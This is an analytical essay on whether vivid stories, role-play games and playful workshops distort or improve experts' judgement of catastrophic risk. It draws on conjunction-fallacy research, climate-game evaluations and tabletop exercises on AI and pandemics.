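Players can at least argue with the rules of a game. It is harder to argue with the feeling that something they have just acted out, watched or written could easily happen. Sceptics about creative framing distrust that feeling, and their argument goes like this:

1. A story or game needs details that a report can leave out.
2. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable.
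3. A well-chosen detail nonetheless makes the story feel more probable.
4. Experts make this mistake too.
5. Creative framing can therefore leave experts with a worse judgement of a risk than they had before.

Vivid stories can distort people's judgement of risk without anyone lying or exaggerating. A story in which every detail is plausible would distort it too, and might distort it the most.

### The arithmetic of added detail

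Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, and usually makes it less so. The probability that events A and B both happen is P(A) × P(B given A). The second factor can't be greater than 1, so P(A and B) can't be greater than P(A).

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a worldwide grain shortage in the next ten years at 10 per cent. A game designer makes this more concrete by having a giant volcanic eruption cause the shortage. If eruptions would cause one in five such shortages, the chance of a shortage caused by an eruption is 10 per cent × 1/5, or 2 per cent. The designer then adds a ban on grain exports by the main exporters. If they would impose one in half of those cases, the chance of the whole scenario is 1 per cent. The scenario is now much easier to picture than a grain shortage with no stated cause, but it is only a tenth as likely as a shortage from any cause.

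The conjunction fallacy is rating a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, reports the classic test on experts. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

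The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The effect was in the same direction but smaller for a question about oil. Forecasters put the probability of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the probability of the same fall along with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent. Students also gave a higher probability to the more detailed version of a disaster. They gave 2.2 per cent to a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people, and 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

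Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a man under police investigation and asked students to rank several possibilities by likelihood. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50 per cent did. A motive tends to raise the estimate if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and would not have occurred to the reader, and inventing such motives is part of a screenwriter's job.

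### How far the Istanbul result reaches

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Perhaps the people asked about the suspension alone had not thought of Poland. In that case, the other group learned something useful from the longer question, and the real mistake was the first group's failure of imagination, as supporters of creative work would expect.

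That can't be the whole explanation, though. Tversky and Kahneman also asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second group, even though it is part of the first. Nearly everyone already knows that older men have heart attacks, so reminding them of it is unlikely to have caused the error. Statistical training helped people who could compare two such statements directly, but it did little for people who saw only one, and workshop participants usually get the story without a plainer version to compare it with.

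Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could help planners by stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They named another distortion that sceptics of creative framing could cite. Scenarios lead people to overrate an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan's failure. If a laboratory could release a dangerous virus in fifty obscure ways, a gripping story about one of them might make people underestimate the total risk of a release.

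### Reasoning from fiction

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, objects to using films and novels even as a starting point for discussion. According to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*, he coined that term in a 2003 talk. When he brought up advanced AI, people answered more than half the time with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

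Part of Yudkowsky's complaint is that storytellers have to entertain. He quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes beating an army of robots. But he thinks even the most diligent author has a problem, because "stories don't use probability distributions". An author has to choose one outcome where a forecaster could divide belief among several. The scene Yudkowsky writes to illustrate this is unreadable as a story, because the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

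He also describes the problem in terms of information. One bit of evidence halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so picking out one possibility from about 10³⁰ takes 100 bits. He treats the future shown in *The Matrix* as roughly that specific. Most of the work is finding enough evidence to take such a possibility seriously, and people who start by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" skip this step. They also accept the film's premise of a war between humans and machines, so they ask who will win.

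Yudkowsky thinks viewers treat the films as historical cases, as though the events had happened on another planet, even though they don't believe them. He once caught himself doing this. When someone cited an unimpressive character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt that brain implants would increase intelligence much, Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware.

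His evidence is a handful of conversations, so he shows that people sometimes reason like this, but not how often. His most serious charge is that other people's stories stop us from imagining anything ourselves. That charge counts against a workshop that discusses *Dr. Strangelove*, as CSER's hosts planned to do in 2022, but much less against researchers who write their own storylines in ParEvo. Role-play falls somewhere in between. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising grew more worried about war after watching games whose rules they had helped write, which comes close to treating fiction as history. But their players, unlike characters in a film, made their own decisions.

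### What happened to audiences

The 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which an ocean current shuts down and an ice age arrives almost at once, is a test of whether vivid detail always makes a disaster feel likelier. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006) surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Only 5 per cent said they had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films.

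Viewers' average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale after the film. Their average rating of how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale. Lowe and colleagues summarise this fall as weaker belief in extreme events. But they asked about the sudden change shown in the film only after the viewing, so they could not tell whether the film had lowered the average likelihood rating for that change, which was 4.34. Both measured changes were small, and the survey had no comparison group.

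Eighty-three per cent of the viewers correctly named fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the freeze in the plot, but viewers were less sure how much of the film to believe. One complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

This counts against the sceptics' argument, which predicts that detail will push estimates up. But it supports a broader version of their worry, that estimates depend on the quality of the storytelling. A believable motive raises them and an unbelievable ice age lowers them, though neither is much evidence of the real probability.

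Two experiments reported in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) support the same conclusion. Some participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about how an imagined event affected their own lives, while an AI system suggested the next few words. The event was a cut in science funding in one experiment (1,007 participants in total) and a cyberattack on satellites in the other (894). Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

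The writers felt closer to the issue than readers of the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. Their support for protective policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer views about funding.

Here too, details helped the stories with some participants and hurt them with others. A 14-month wait for a medical specialist was the second most common reason people gave both for the funding story's success and for its failure. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Ashkinaze and colleagues did not ask how probable the attack was, so participants may have come to favour more spending on a risk without any better idea of its likelihood. But about a third of the favourable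 comments on the satellite story described learning how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites.

For AI, the closest recent study looks at an argument, not a story. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event. Soares, who runs an AI safety institute, argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. In about an hour, respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

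Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Ten experts are far too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, Ashkinaze and colleagues also found mostly weaker effects among people who knew the topic. The Istanbul analysts knew about forecasting but not necessarily about Soviet policy, so specialists in a particular risk may be harder to sway than they were.

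If stories cannot distort a volcanologist's estimate, the volcanologist may also be unable to learn from them, which would be a drawback for creative workshops.

### The hazards that practitioners list

People who run these sessions warn of more practical dangers. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre cautions that humour can distract people from what matters and look like an unacceptable use of time and money. Humour can also divide a group, and it can disparage people if participants speak too freely and somebody says something that cannot be excused as a joke.

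Acrobatics carries the same risks, along with injury and unwanted touching. The Climate Centre requires a certified teacher, lets anyone watch instead of taking part, and advises organisers to drop the exercise if they can't make it safe and inclusive.

The complaint that these workshops waste time deserves more attention. An official who spends an afternoon juggling may have trouble justifying it to a minister, even if the official learned something. People who expect the workshops to waste their time probably don't attend, so favourable reports come mainly from people who were willing to take part.

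The list omits the danger that participants will misjudge how likely a catastrophe is. That may be reasonable for floods, where a hydrologist can check a story against the records, but it is less reasonable for human extinction, which has no such records.

### Three replies

Supporters can answer that plain statistics mislead people as well. The heart-attack question contained no story, only percentages, and 65 per cent of students got it wrong. When Tversky and Kahneman asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share of wrong answers dropped to 25 per cent. It dropped further, to 11 per cent, when students first had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

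The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that wording questions as frequencies makes many such biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with his wish to discredit Tversky and Kahneman's earlier findings. That seems fair, since they had themselves reported the benefit of counting.

The reply doesn't show that stories are any better than statistics, but it suggests a simple precaution. Before a game about an eruption and a grain shortage, a facilitator could ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a grain shortage, and then how many contain both a shortage and an eruption. This may work less well for possible futures than for men in a survey, because people can easily imagine counting men.

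Another reply is that presenting several contrasting scenarios makes people less likely to fix on one. ParEvo is designed so that participants read rival storylines before judging them. This is a sensible precaution, but each storyline has its own persuasive details, and a group could still overrate all of them. Asking participants to make their probabilities for competing futures add up to no more than 100 per cent would expose the problem.

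Supporters also rely on debriefing to correct mistakes. The Climate Centre allows 5 to 15 minutes of discussion after an acrobatic show of about the same length. The audience is supposed to relate the performance to the policy issue and share new ideas, which is more likely to extend the analogy than to test it.

Explaining an error about probability can correct it. Tversky and Kahneman gave 88 students a puzzle about rolls of a coloured die, in which the longer of two sequences contained the shorter one and so could not be more probable. Shown a correct and an incorrect argument, 76 per cent picked the correct one. A similar argument helped much less with the description of Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Stories about catastrophe are more like Linda's description than the die puzzle,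 so a few minutes of explanation may not be enough to correct the errors they cause.

### The two points in dispute

Both sides can accept that a vivid session changes how a risk feels, but they disagree about whether it also improves experts' understanding. Supporters can point to the non-experts who discovered what satellites do for them. Sceptics can point to another group of non-experts, the Norwich filmgoers, whose worries about radioactive waste also grew after a film about a sudden freeze.

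The other disagreement is about whether any change lasts and affects experts' work. Lowe and colleagues spoke to 11 of the filmgoers a month later and found that the filmgoers' sense of urgency had faded. One said this happens "as you get on with your day-to-day life". Participants in the 2026 studies answered questions straight after the session, so the results don't show whether any change lasted. An expert's view could also change without affecting the reports they write.

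## Whether scientists understand a risk differently after playing it out

The closest thing to a proper test on scientists comes from climate research. Between May 2018 and December 2019, 84 people, 37 per cent of them scientists, played a game about climate tipping points. A tipping point is a threshold at which a little more warming sets off a large and possibly irreversible change in part of the climate system, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Van Beek, Milkoreit and colleagues asked the players the same questions before and after the game, and published the answers in *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points* (2022).

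The game's designers had intended it for diplomats at the UN climate talks. In an earlier survey, 61 per cent of negotiators had been unfamiliar with the concept of tipping points. But diplomats are short of time, spread around the world and worried about confidentiality, and they made up only 8 per cent of the players. This disappointed the designers, but it gave them one of the few sets of answers from before and after play by a mostly technical audience.

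### The negotiation and the stories

The workshop began with a talk about the science and the rules. Players then acted as diplomats, each with a national budget and instructions from their government. They negotiated face to face and divided their money among cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate, developing technology to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and international climate finance.

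These decisions went into a simple computer model, which calculated their combined effect on the world's temperature and economy over the next five years. The model also updated the chance of passing each tipping point, then rolled digital dice to decide whether it was passed. Everyone saw the results on a large screen before the next round. The five rounds covered 2018 to 2043.

The model covered five tipping points. Coral reefs had passed theirs before the first round. The West Antarctic ice sheet and the Arctic summer sea ice each started with a less than 10 per cent chance of tipping. The boreal forests and the Indian monsoon had no chance of tipping at the starting temperature, and that could change only if the world got hot enough. Once the world had passed a tipping point, the affected countries received a card in every later round describing the damage and what it would cost them.

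The players then dropped their roles as diplomats and, in small groups, made up stories about people living with the results of the negotiations in 2118. The researchers gave each group a place, a character, an opening and some facts about the local climate. The groups shared their stories, and a researcher led a debriefing.

### What the surveys found

Half of the players (42 people) completed both surveys. Of them, 57 per cent were scientists and 19 per cent worked for non-governmental organisations. Scientists are not necessarily specialists in tipping points, and one who studies clouds may know little more about boreal forests than a diplomat does.

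The table shows the average answers to six of the questions. A significant change is one that chance alone would rarely produce.

| Question | Scale | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about tipping points | 1–5 | 4.46 | 4.62 | No |
| Seriousness of the risk | 1–5 | 4.50 | 4.55 | No |
| Risk to the player personally | 1–5 | 3.51 | 3.61 | No |
| Likelihood of coral reef dieback | 1–7 | 5.50 | 6.41 | Yes |
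| Likelihood of losing Arctic summer sea ice | 1–7 | 5.47 | 4.91 | Yes |
| Time until boreal forest change has its effects | 1–3 | 1.55 | 1.87 | Yes (more distant) |

Concern hardly rose after the game, probably in part because of a ceiling effect. Before playing, 58 per cent of players were already "extremely concerned" and 54 per cent thought the risk "extremely serious". These were the highest answers available, so players who chose them could not report an increase afterwards. Van Beek and colleagues suspect that worried people were more likely to accept the invitation.

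The ceiling doesn't explain everything. About four players in ten still had room to become more concerned. The average rating of personal risk was only 3.51 out of 5, which also left room for an increase, but it barely moved. Players rated the risk to their own country at 3.95 and to other countries at 4.7, and the game did not significantly change that gap. Van Beek and colleagues suggest that people who represent another country in a negotiation may not apply what they learn to their own country or their own lives. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the theory that role-play makes distant risks feel closer.

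A ceiling effect in measures of concern also matters less for experts, because how worried they are is a poor guide to how well they understand a risk. The answers that changed were those on likelihood and timing, which come closest to measuring what players thought would happen.

*Serious gaming for climate tipping points* (van Beek, 2018), an earlier master's thesis on the same game, had more encouraging results. It reported that the game increased players' concern but not their sense that anyone could influence the outcome. The thesis can only have covered the early sessions, and the increase in concern was no longer significant in the larger set of answers.

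### Beliefs that followed what happened in the game

Before the workshop, 13 per cent of players thought it virtually certain that coral reefs would pass their tipping point, and afterwards 53 per cent did. But the players had heard in the opening talk that scientists believe the reefs have already passed it. The game then treated this as a fact and charged the affected countries for it round after round. The repeated charges may have reinforced the point, but a single slide might have been enough to produce the same change.

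Van Beek and colleagues expected the game to make the loss of Arctic summer sea ice seem more likely, but players came to think it less likely. This result has no simple explanation. The dice had triggered this tipping point in only three of the eight workshops. (The paper gives the number of workshops as both seven and eight.) The boreal forests never passed their tipping point in any workshop, because the simulated world did not get hot enough by 2043, and players came to see that change as further off. The designers admit that they had not considered this possibility.

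Both results can be read charitably. Players' initial estimates for the sea ice averaged 5.47 out of 7, well above the middle of the scale. They then watched a model in which the initial chance was below 10 per cent, and may have lowered their estimates because they trusted it. Likewise, a player who concluded that the boreal forests were safe for a few decades had understood the model correctly, whether or not the model was right.

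The less charitable reading is that players mistook luck for evidence. If the chance of losing the sea ice were 10 per cent in every round, the chance of keeping it through all five rounds would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so most groups would never lose it. A group that kept its ice would have learned no more about the Arctic than a group that lost it, so its members would have been wrong to leave feeling safer.

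Because the dice divided the workshops at random, the researchers could have compared players who lost the ice with players who kept it. They seem not to have reported such a comparison, and with 42 people spread over eight workshops, it would have provided little evidence. The sea-ice result is also somewhat weak, because with ten questions, one answer may well change noticeably by chance. A strict correction for this would require a p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if the game had no effect) below 0.005, but the sea-ice result's was 0.01.

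A text adventure driven by ChatGPT and set in imagined climate futures had a similar effect. Its designers mainly wanted to assess players' attitudes, not change them, but *Eternagram* (2024) reports that the attitudes moved towards those of the game world. The designers call this effect unanticipated and limited, though it fits the sceptics' complaint that players pick up a designer's assumptions.

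### Where the claim about distance comes from

The surveys in the tipping-point study do not support its best-known finding, stated in the abstract, that the game "reduced the psychological distance of tipping points" and made them feel more real. Among the players as a whole, distance did not fall significantly in place, time or personal relevance, and boreal forests seemed further away after the game. The one exception was that non-scientists saw the effects of coral loss as closer.

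The claim rests on what participants wrote in open answers and said in the debriefings. One said that the game "made me think about how they will impact me, my family, my town". Another said that concrete narratives "force you to make it real". Van Beek and colleagues attribute this mainly to the stories about 2118. The comments conflict with the surveys, and the researchers explicitly favour the comments.

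The debriefing comments may reflect changes that the surveys missed, because a question with three possible answers is a crude measure of how close the future feels. But the comments came only from people who chose to speak in front of the researchers who had made the game, and someone who felt nothing during the storytelling was unlikely to say so. The people who spoke were also not quite the same group as those who completed both surveys.

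Evidence for the storytelling explanation is mixed at best. *I Can See Clearly Now* reports a preregistered experiment in which some participants imagined themselves experiencing climate-related events, while a comparison group thought about the future in another way. Those who imagined the events did not see the risk as higher. A group story at the end of a long negotiation may have a stronger effect than this short exercise, but the storytelling had no comparison group.

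Other papers have nonetheless repeated the claim without its qualifications. A literature review, *Exploring the role and mechanisms of environmental serious games*, lists what appears to be the same study as showing that the game "effectively reduced" psychological distance. Climate researchers who made a different game cite the study for the same point. An organiser of an existential-risk workshop who read these summaries could easily conclude that a study had already shown that role-play reduces psychological distance among scientists.

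### What nobody can conclude without a control group

Van Beek and colleagues had no control group of similar people who answered the same surveys without playing, so they acknowledge that they cannot say the game caused any of the changes. The talk may have changed players' minds about coral. Four of the workshops also took place alongside UN climate talks, where participants had many other chances to hear about the climate. Answering a survey may also have prompted some of them to think harder about the questions.

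The gap also means that no one can conclude the game failed. The small rise in concern might have been real but too small to detect among 42 people. Nor can anyone say whether playing works better than being told, which is what an organiser with a limited budget most needs to know. Van Beek and colleagues suggest comparing players with people who attend a panel discussion of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. That would be a fair comparison, since scientists already go to such panels.

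*Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* reports a study in which members of the British public played either a choose-your-own story about a future climate or a placebo game. Afterwards, 72 per cent of those who had played the climate game said they had imagined their future selves, compared with 49 per cent of the placebo group. The climate game made a difference, but a study without a placebo group could have credited it with the full 72 per cent.

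### Three other climate games

Three evaluations of other climate games, all without control groups, help to show what the tipping-point study could and couldn't detect. *Using a Game to Engage Stakeholders in Extreme Event Attribution Science* (Parker, Cornforth and colleagues, 2016) describes CAULDRON, in which players try to work out whether climate change has made droughts more likely. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) evaluates World Climate, another simulation of UN negotiations. The newest evaluation, *ClimarisQ* (Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues, 2026), covers a free game for phones and web browsers.

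| Study | Audience | When players answered | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Beek and colleagues | 84 players, largely scientists and NGO staff | Before and after | Beliefs about particular tipping points changed, but overall concern did not |
| Parker and colleagues | Mainly climate scientists and students; 124 questionnaires | After | Most said they knew slightly more |
| Rooney-Varga and colleagues | 2,042 players in eight countries, mostly students | Before and after | Small gains in knowledge, urgency, hope and intention to act |
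| Faranda and colleagues | 77 volunteers, mostly highly educated | After | More reflection than new facts |

CAULDRON, a game Pablo Suarez helped create, addresses the problem of reading too much into dice. Pairs of players run a farming country and gamble on how much rain will fall. Each pair has a die inside a closed cylinder with one clear side, so they can see only the face that comes up. At first, one face in six means drought. After some years in the game, the facilitator announces that the climate has been changing and hands out new cylinders. Some of these contain a die with two drought faces, but nobody tells the players which ones.

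The players then become scientists and have to decide whether their own risk has changed. They have a few years of rainfall records and a limited number of rolls of a third die, which stands for a climate model. Finally, they negotiate under a time limit over who should pay for the losses. In the debriefing they open the cylinders and see what they had been rolling.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is a good lesson. Over six years, a die with one drought face produces two or more droughts about 26 per cent of the time, while a die with two drought faces produces one or none about 35 per cent of the time. A country whose risk has doubled can therefore look safer than one whose risk hasn't changed. If the tipping-point players had first opened a few cylinders, they might have given less weight to the survival of their sea ice.

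It is unclear how much CAULDRON's players learned about how scientists attribute extreme weather to climate change. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 73 per cent said their knowledge of this had slightly improved, and 17 per cent said it had greatly improved. But Parker and colleagues did not test players' understanding, and they did not survey them before the game because it would take time and might put them off. Seven people answered a follow-up survey months later. Their ideas varied widely and included two mistakes the game was meant to prevent: blaming climate change for most extreme weather, and putting everything down to chance. Parker and colleagues warn that players may not have learned as much as they think.

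Scientists at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, were the group most like the experts at a workshop on catastrophic risk. They already knew the subject, and they helped most by improving how the game represented the risk. They wanted it to show more of the uncertainty in climate models, and suggested giving players a model of the unchanged climate so that players could check how good the models were. It is less clear that the game improved the scientists' own understanding of the risk.

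The designers of CAULDRON, mostly climate scientists, had hoped to play it with the diplomats who negotiate over climate losses. Because the subject was too controversial, they held only one such session, with a single country's delegates. They write that they became much more aware of how limited a role their science could play in those negotiations. This changed how they understood the politics, but the change came more from dealing with the diplomats than from playing the game.

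The best evidence that players learned how something works comes from World Climate. Many people, including highly educated ones, don't realize that carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising even if emissions level off. This happens because people emit about twice as much as oceans and plants absorb, just as a bath keeps filling if the tap runs faster than the drain. Players learn this when they are disappointed by the results of their first round of promises and ask the facilitator why. Their average score for understanding it rose from 0.33 before the session to 0.50 after, on a 0–1 scale. This is more convincing than a rise in worry because the score is based on a question with a right answer.

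The session also included a slide presentation and an explanation from the facilitator, so the game may account for only part of the gains. Only 42 per cent of participants provided usable answers to both surveys. But 44 per cent of participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of volunteers. World Climate is therefore much less open than the tipping-point game to the objection that only people already convinced about climate change take part.

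Rooney-Varga and colleagues found ceiling effects too. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.59 to 0.69 among the third of players who began with the least sense of urgency, and slipped from 0.88 to 0.87 among the third who began with the most. Some of this pattern would be expected without any game, because people with unusually low or high scores on one survey tend to score a little closer to the average on the next. That tendency can't explain why the average for all players rose, but it means the game's effect on the least engaged players was probably smaller than their measured gain.

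Players who gained more urgency and hope also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to this change. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to use games to mobilise the public, but it matters less to researchers who want to understand a risk better.

ClimarisQ's players were closer to being experts than World Climate's were. The player makes policy for an unnamed place and has to keep ecology, money and popularity above zero while rising carbon dioxide makes heatwaves, floods and droughts more frequent. Many respondents said they had learned no new facts because they already knew the science. But several of them said the game helped them appreciate how hard it is to balance the environment against budgets and public opinion, and some mentioned that extreme events can strike even after prudent decisions.

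Reflection is probably what a game can most realistically offer a specialist. An atmospheric physicist has little to learn about carbon dioxide from a phone game, but may never have had to cancel a sensible policy because it was unpopular. However, a player's claim to have reflected is very hard to test. Faranda and colleagues relied on what volunteers reported about themselves after playing, and didn't ask how long they had played. They also made the game, and they describe their evaluation as exploratory.

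### From climate change to AI and engineered pandemics

Some of these results should carry over to risks that have no precedent, because they probably depend on general human habits. People who play a game about a laboratory leak will probably also pay attention to what happened in their own session, repeat what they heard in the opening talk, and speak up in the debriefing if they enjoyed themselves. Tipping points also resemble existential risks more closely than ordinary floods do, because they are very large, perhaps irreversible, and hard to date, and most players have never lived through one.

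The main difference is whether players' new beliefs can be checked against records. World Climate's model reproduces climate records going back to 1850, so a player who ends up agreeing with it has probably moved closer to the truth. No such record exists for a race to build advanced AI, so when players of Intelligence Rising come to share the assumptions in its rules, that shows only that the designers have persuaded them. A mistake like the one about sea ice would also be worse in a game about AI. A scientist whom the dice had misled about the Arctic could check the satellite data, but someone who left a peaceful game feeling relaxed about AI would have nothing comparable to check.

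Engineered pandemics fall somewhere in between. Natural outbreaks provide a lot of evidence about how diseases spread and how hospitals cope, so a game could teach an official something true about both. They provide much less evidence about who might build a virus or how much AI would help them.

Ceiling effects may also differ between risks. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Their views may have changed since then, but researchers who gave that answer could still have raised their estimates a long way. The experts at the Harvard event had not started noticeably higher than the newcomers, so a ceiling probably doesn't explain why none of them raised their estimates. They may have heard the arguments before, in which case a game would need to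 show experts something new rather than make a familiar argument more vivid.

Two sets of exercises by RAND, an American research institute, show what people usually record about such games instead. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential*, 119 officials, analysts and specialists took part in ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Their views of the threat depended heavily on whether they thought AI merely added to existing biological dangers or changed them completely. A game might alter that belief, but Shenk and colleagues concentrate on what participants discussed and recommended, and do not seem to have measured whether anyone's view changed.

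Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report similar exercises in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks. The second round introduced an equally capable model with few safeguards and openly available weights, which the ministers could not influence as they had FlowGPT. Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one.

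Lessons about gaps in planning apply outside an exercise more reliably than estimates of likelihood do. If a government has no threshold for declaring an AI crisis, that gap exists whether the chance of a crisis is 2 per cent or 50, and officials can confirm it by checking their own plans. But this tells officials about their government's readiness, and they could learn it without understanding AI any better.

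*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", then read some material and rated the statements again. The same questions would work just as well for measuring experts' beliefs about AI before and after a game.

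## What the workshops' own evaluations measured and what a better test needs

Organisers of creative workshops have mostly asked participants how they felt, not what they believed about a risk. The fullest example is the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's evaluation of the humour and acrobatics it tried out in 2023 for Wellcome's Policy Lab. It surveyed people before and after only six of the 38 sessions. Both surveys were completed by 118 people, at most 8 per cent of the 1,500 or more whom the project reached. Some of the 1,500 may have done little more than look, because the 38 sessions include a two-minute video for a research conference and a cartoon wall at the UN climate talks.

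Participants rated how strongly they felt ten emotions on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| Emotion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 3.42 | 2.42 |
| Sadness | 3.17 | 2.36 |
| Indifference | 2.43 | 1.83 |
| Anger | 2.32 | 1.67 |
| Boredom | 2.30 | 1.51 |
| Enthusiasm | 4.52 | 5.25 |
| Compassion | 4.41 | 4.93 |
| Enjoyment | 4.31 | 5.44 |
| Happiness | 4.27 | 5.01 |
| Awe | 3.22 | 4.34 |

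All ten averages moved in the direction the Climate Centre wanted, and by more than chance would easily explain. The Climate Centre also gives the changes as percentages, such as a 35 per cent rise in awe, but these depend on where the scale starts. If people had given the same answers on a scale from 0 to 6, awe would have risen by 50 per cent. Awe rose by about one point out of a possible six, which is a clearer way to state the change.

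There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how much of this a good discussion or a coffee break would have achieved. People rated themselves straight after the session, for the organisers who had run it, and may have been generous out of politeness. Some of the anxiety may also have been about the session itself, since people about to fall backwards into a colleague's arms have a reason to be nervous beforehand and relieved afterwards. The Climate Centre doesn't identify the six sessions, so it is unclear how many involved acrobatics.

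The surveys did not test participants' knowledge, measure how probable they thought any event was, or track their later decisions. The Climate Centre lists even its Cambridge session on 7 September 2023, apparently the one at CSER, as a workshop on climate change and mental health.

The Climate Centre nonetheless writes that the sessions helped people understand complex issues. That claim rests on written comments, which the staff summarised with help from ChatGPT. They asked it for "up to five main, common themes", and a summary of that kind tends to leave out a complaint only one person made. They don't say how many people expressed each theme, or whether anyone checked the summary against the comments. Some of the comments they quote express hopes about creative methods in general and don't describe any effect of the sessions. For example, one participant wrote that new approaches "might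 trigger something different".

The evaluation suited the project's purpose fairly well. Smith explains in *Work in progress* that Wellcome hoped to find some methods it could use itself and to learn what experimenting in policy work involves. The staff cautioned that "much more evaluation is needed". Their caution is more believable than the claim in *Humor for System Dynamics*, an undated brief by Suarez, Koelle and colleagues, which calls the evidence that humour improves communication and problem solving "irrefutable".

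### Whether people should leave calmer

The Climate Centre counts lower anxiety as an improvement, which makes sense for a session about mental health but less clearly for one about a real danger. An official who has put off preparing for a pandemic may need some anxiety to get started, and an enjoyable workshop could remove it.

Research on climate art gives this worry some support. In *Climate change communication, adaptation, and mitigation through the arts*, Moula, Natsi and colleagues (2026) review a German study of changes to a farmed landscape, which concluded that discomfort can motivate people to change things. They also report that the playful, colourful works at the Paris climate talks made viewers hopeful but hardly made them reflect. But a second analysis of the Paris art linked both positive and negative emotions to support for climate policy, so cheerfulness is not necessarily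 a problem.

Specialists in human extinction may already be so anxious that more anxiety would not help them. If fear makes them avoid thinking about the worst scenarios, being calmer could let them examine those scenarios for longer. An analyst who arrives anxious, puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and leaves calm with the same estimate has probably benefited. But if the estimate drops to 5 per cent only because the juggling was fun, the session has distorted the analyst's judgement. The Climate Centre's survey would record the same success in both cases.

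A University of Amsterdam account (2026) of a session on climate comedy acknowledges that humour can trivialise the crisis, but adds that many practitioners find this tension productive. They may be right, but people who found it unproductive have probably stopped doing climate comedy, so their views may be missing.

### Evaluations of scientists and officials

Other evaluations have studied people closer to a technical audience but have the same gap. In *Climate Stories* (Woodley, Barr and colleagues, 2022), 19 climate scientists from the Met Office and the University of Exeter spent three days in May 2018 at a country estate in south-west England. They tried print-making, creative writing, theatre and song-writing, then each developed a piece of work in one of these forms. The evaluators collected the scientists' diaries and interviewed them on the last day.

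The scientists became more confident. One, who has dyslexia, read aloud for the first time since school. Woodley and colleagues write of "long-lasting benefits", but the diary entry they cite as evidence dates from the retreat. They were studying how scientists communicate, so they had no reason to test whether anyone understood the climate better. One scientist wrote of being used to "needing to be right" before speaking up, and of finding creative work different. Not having to be right probably helps people write songs and suggest ideas, but somebody still has to check the ideas afterwards.

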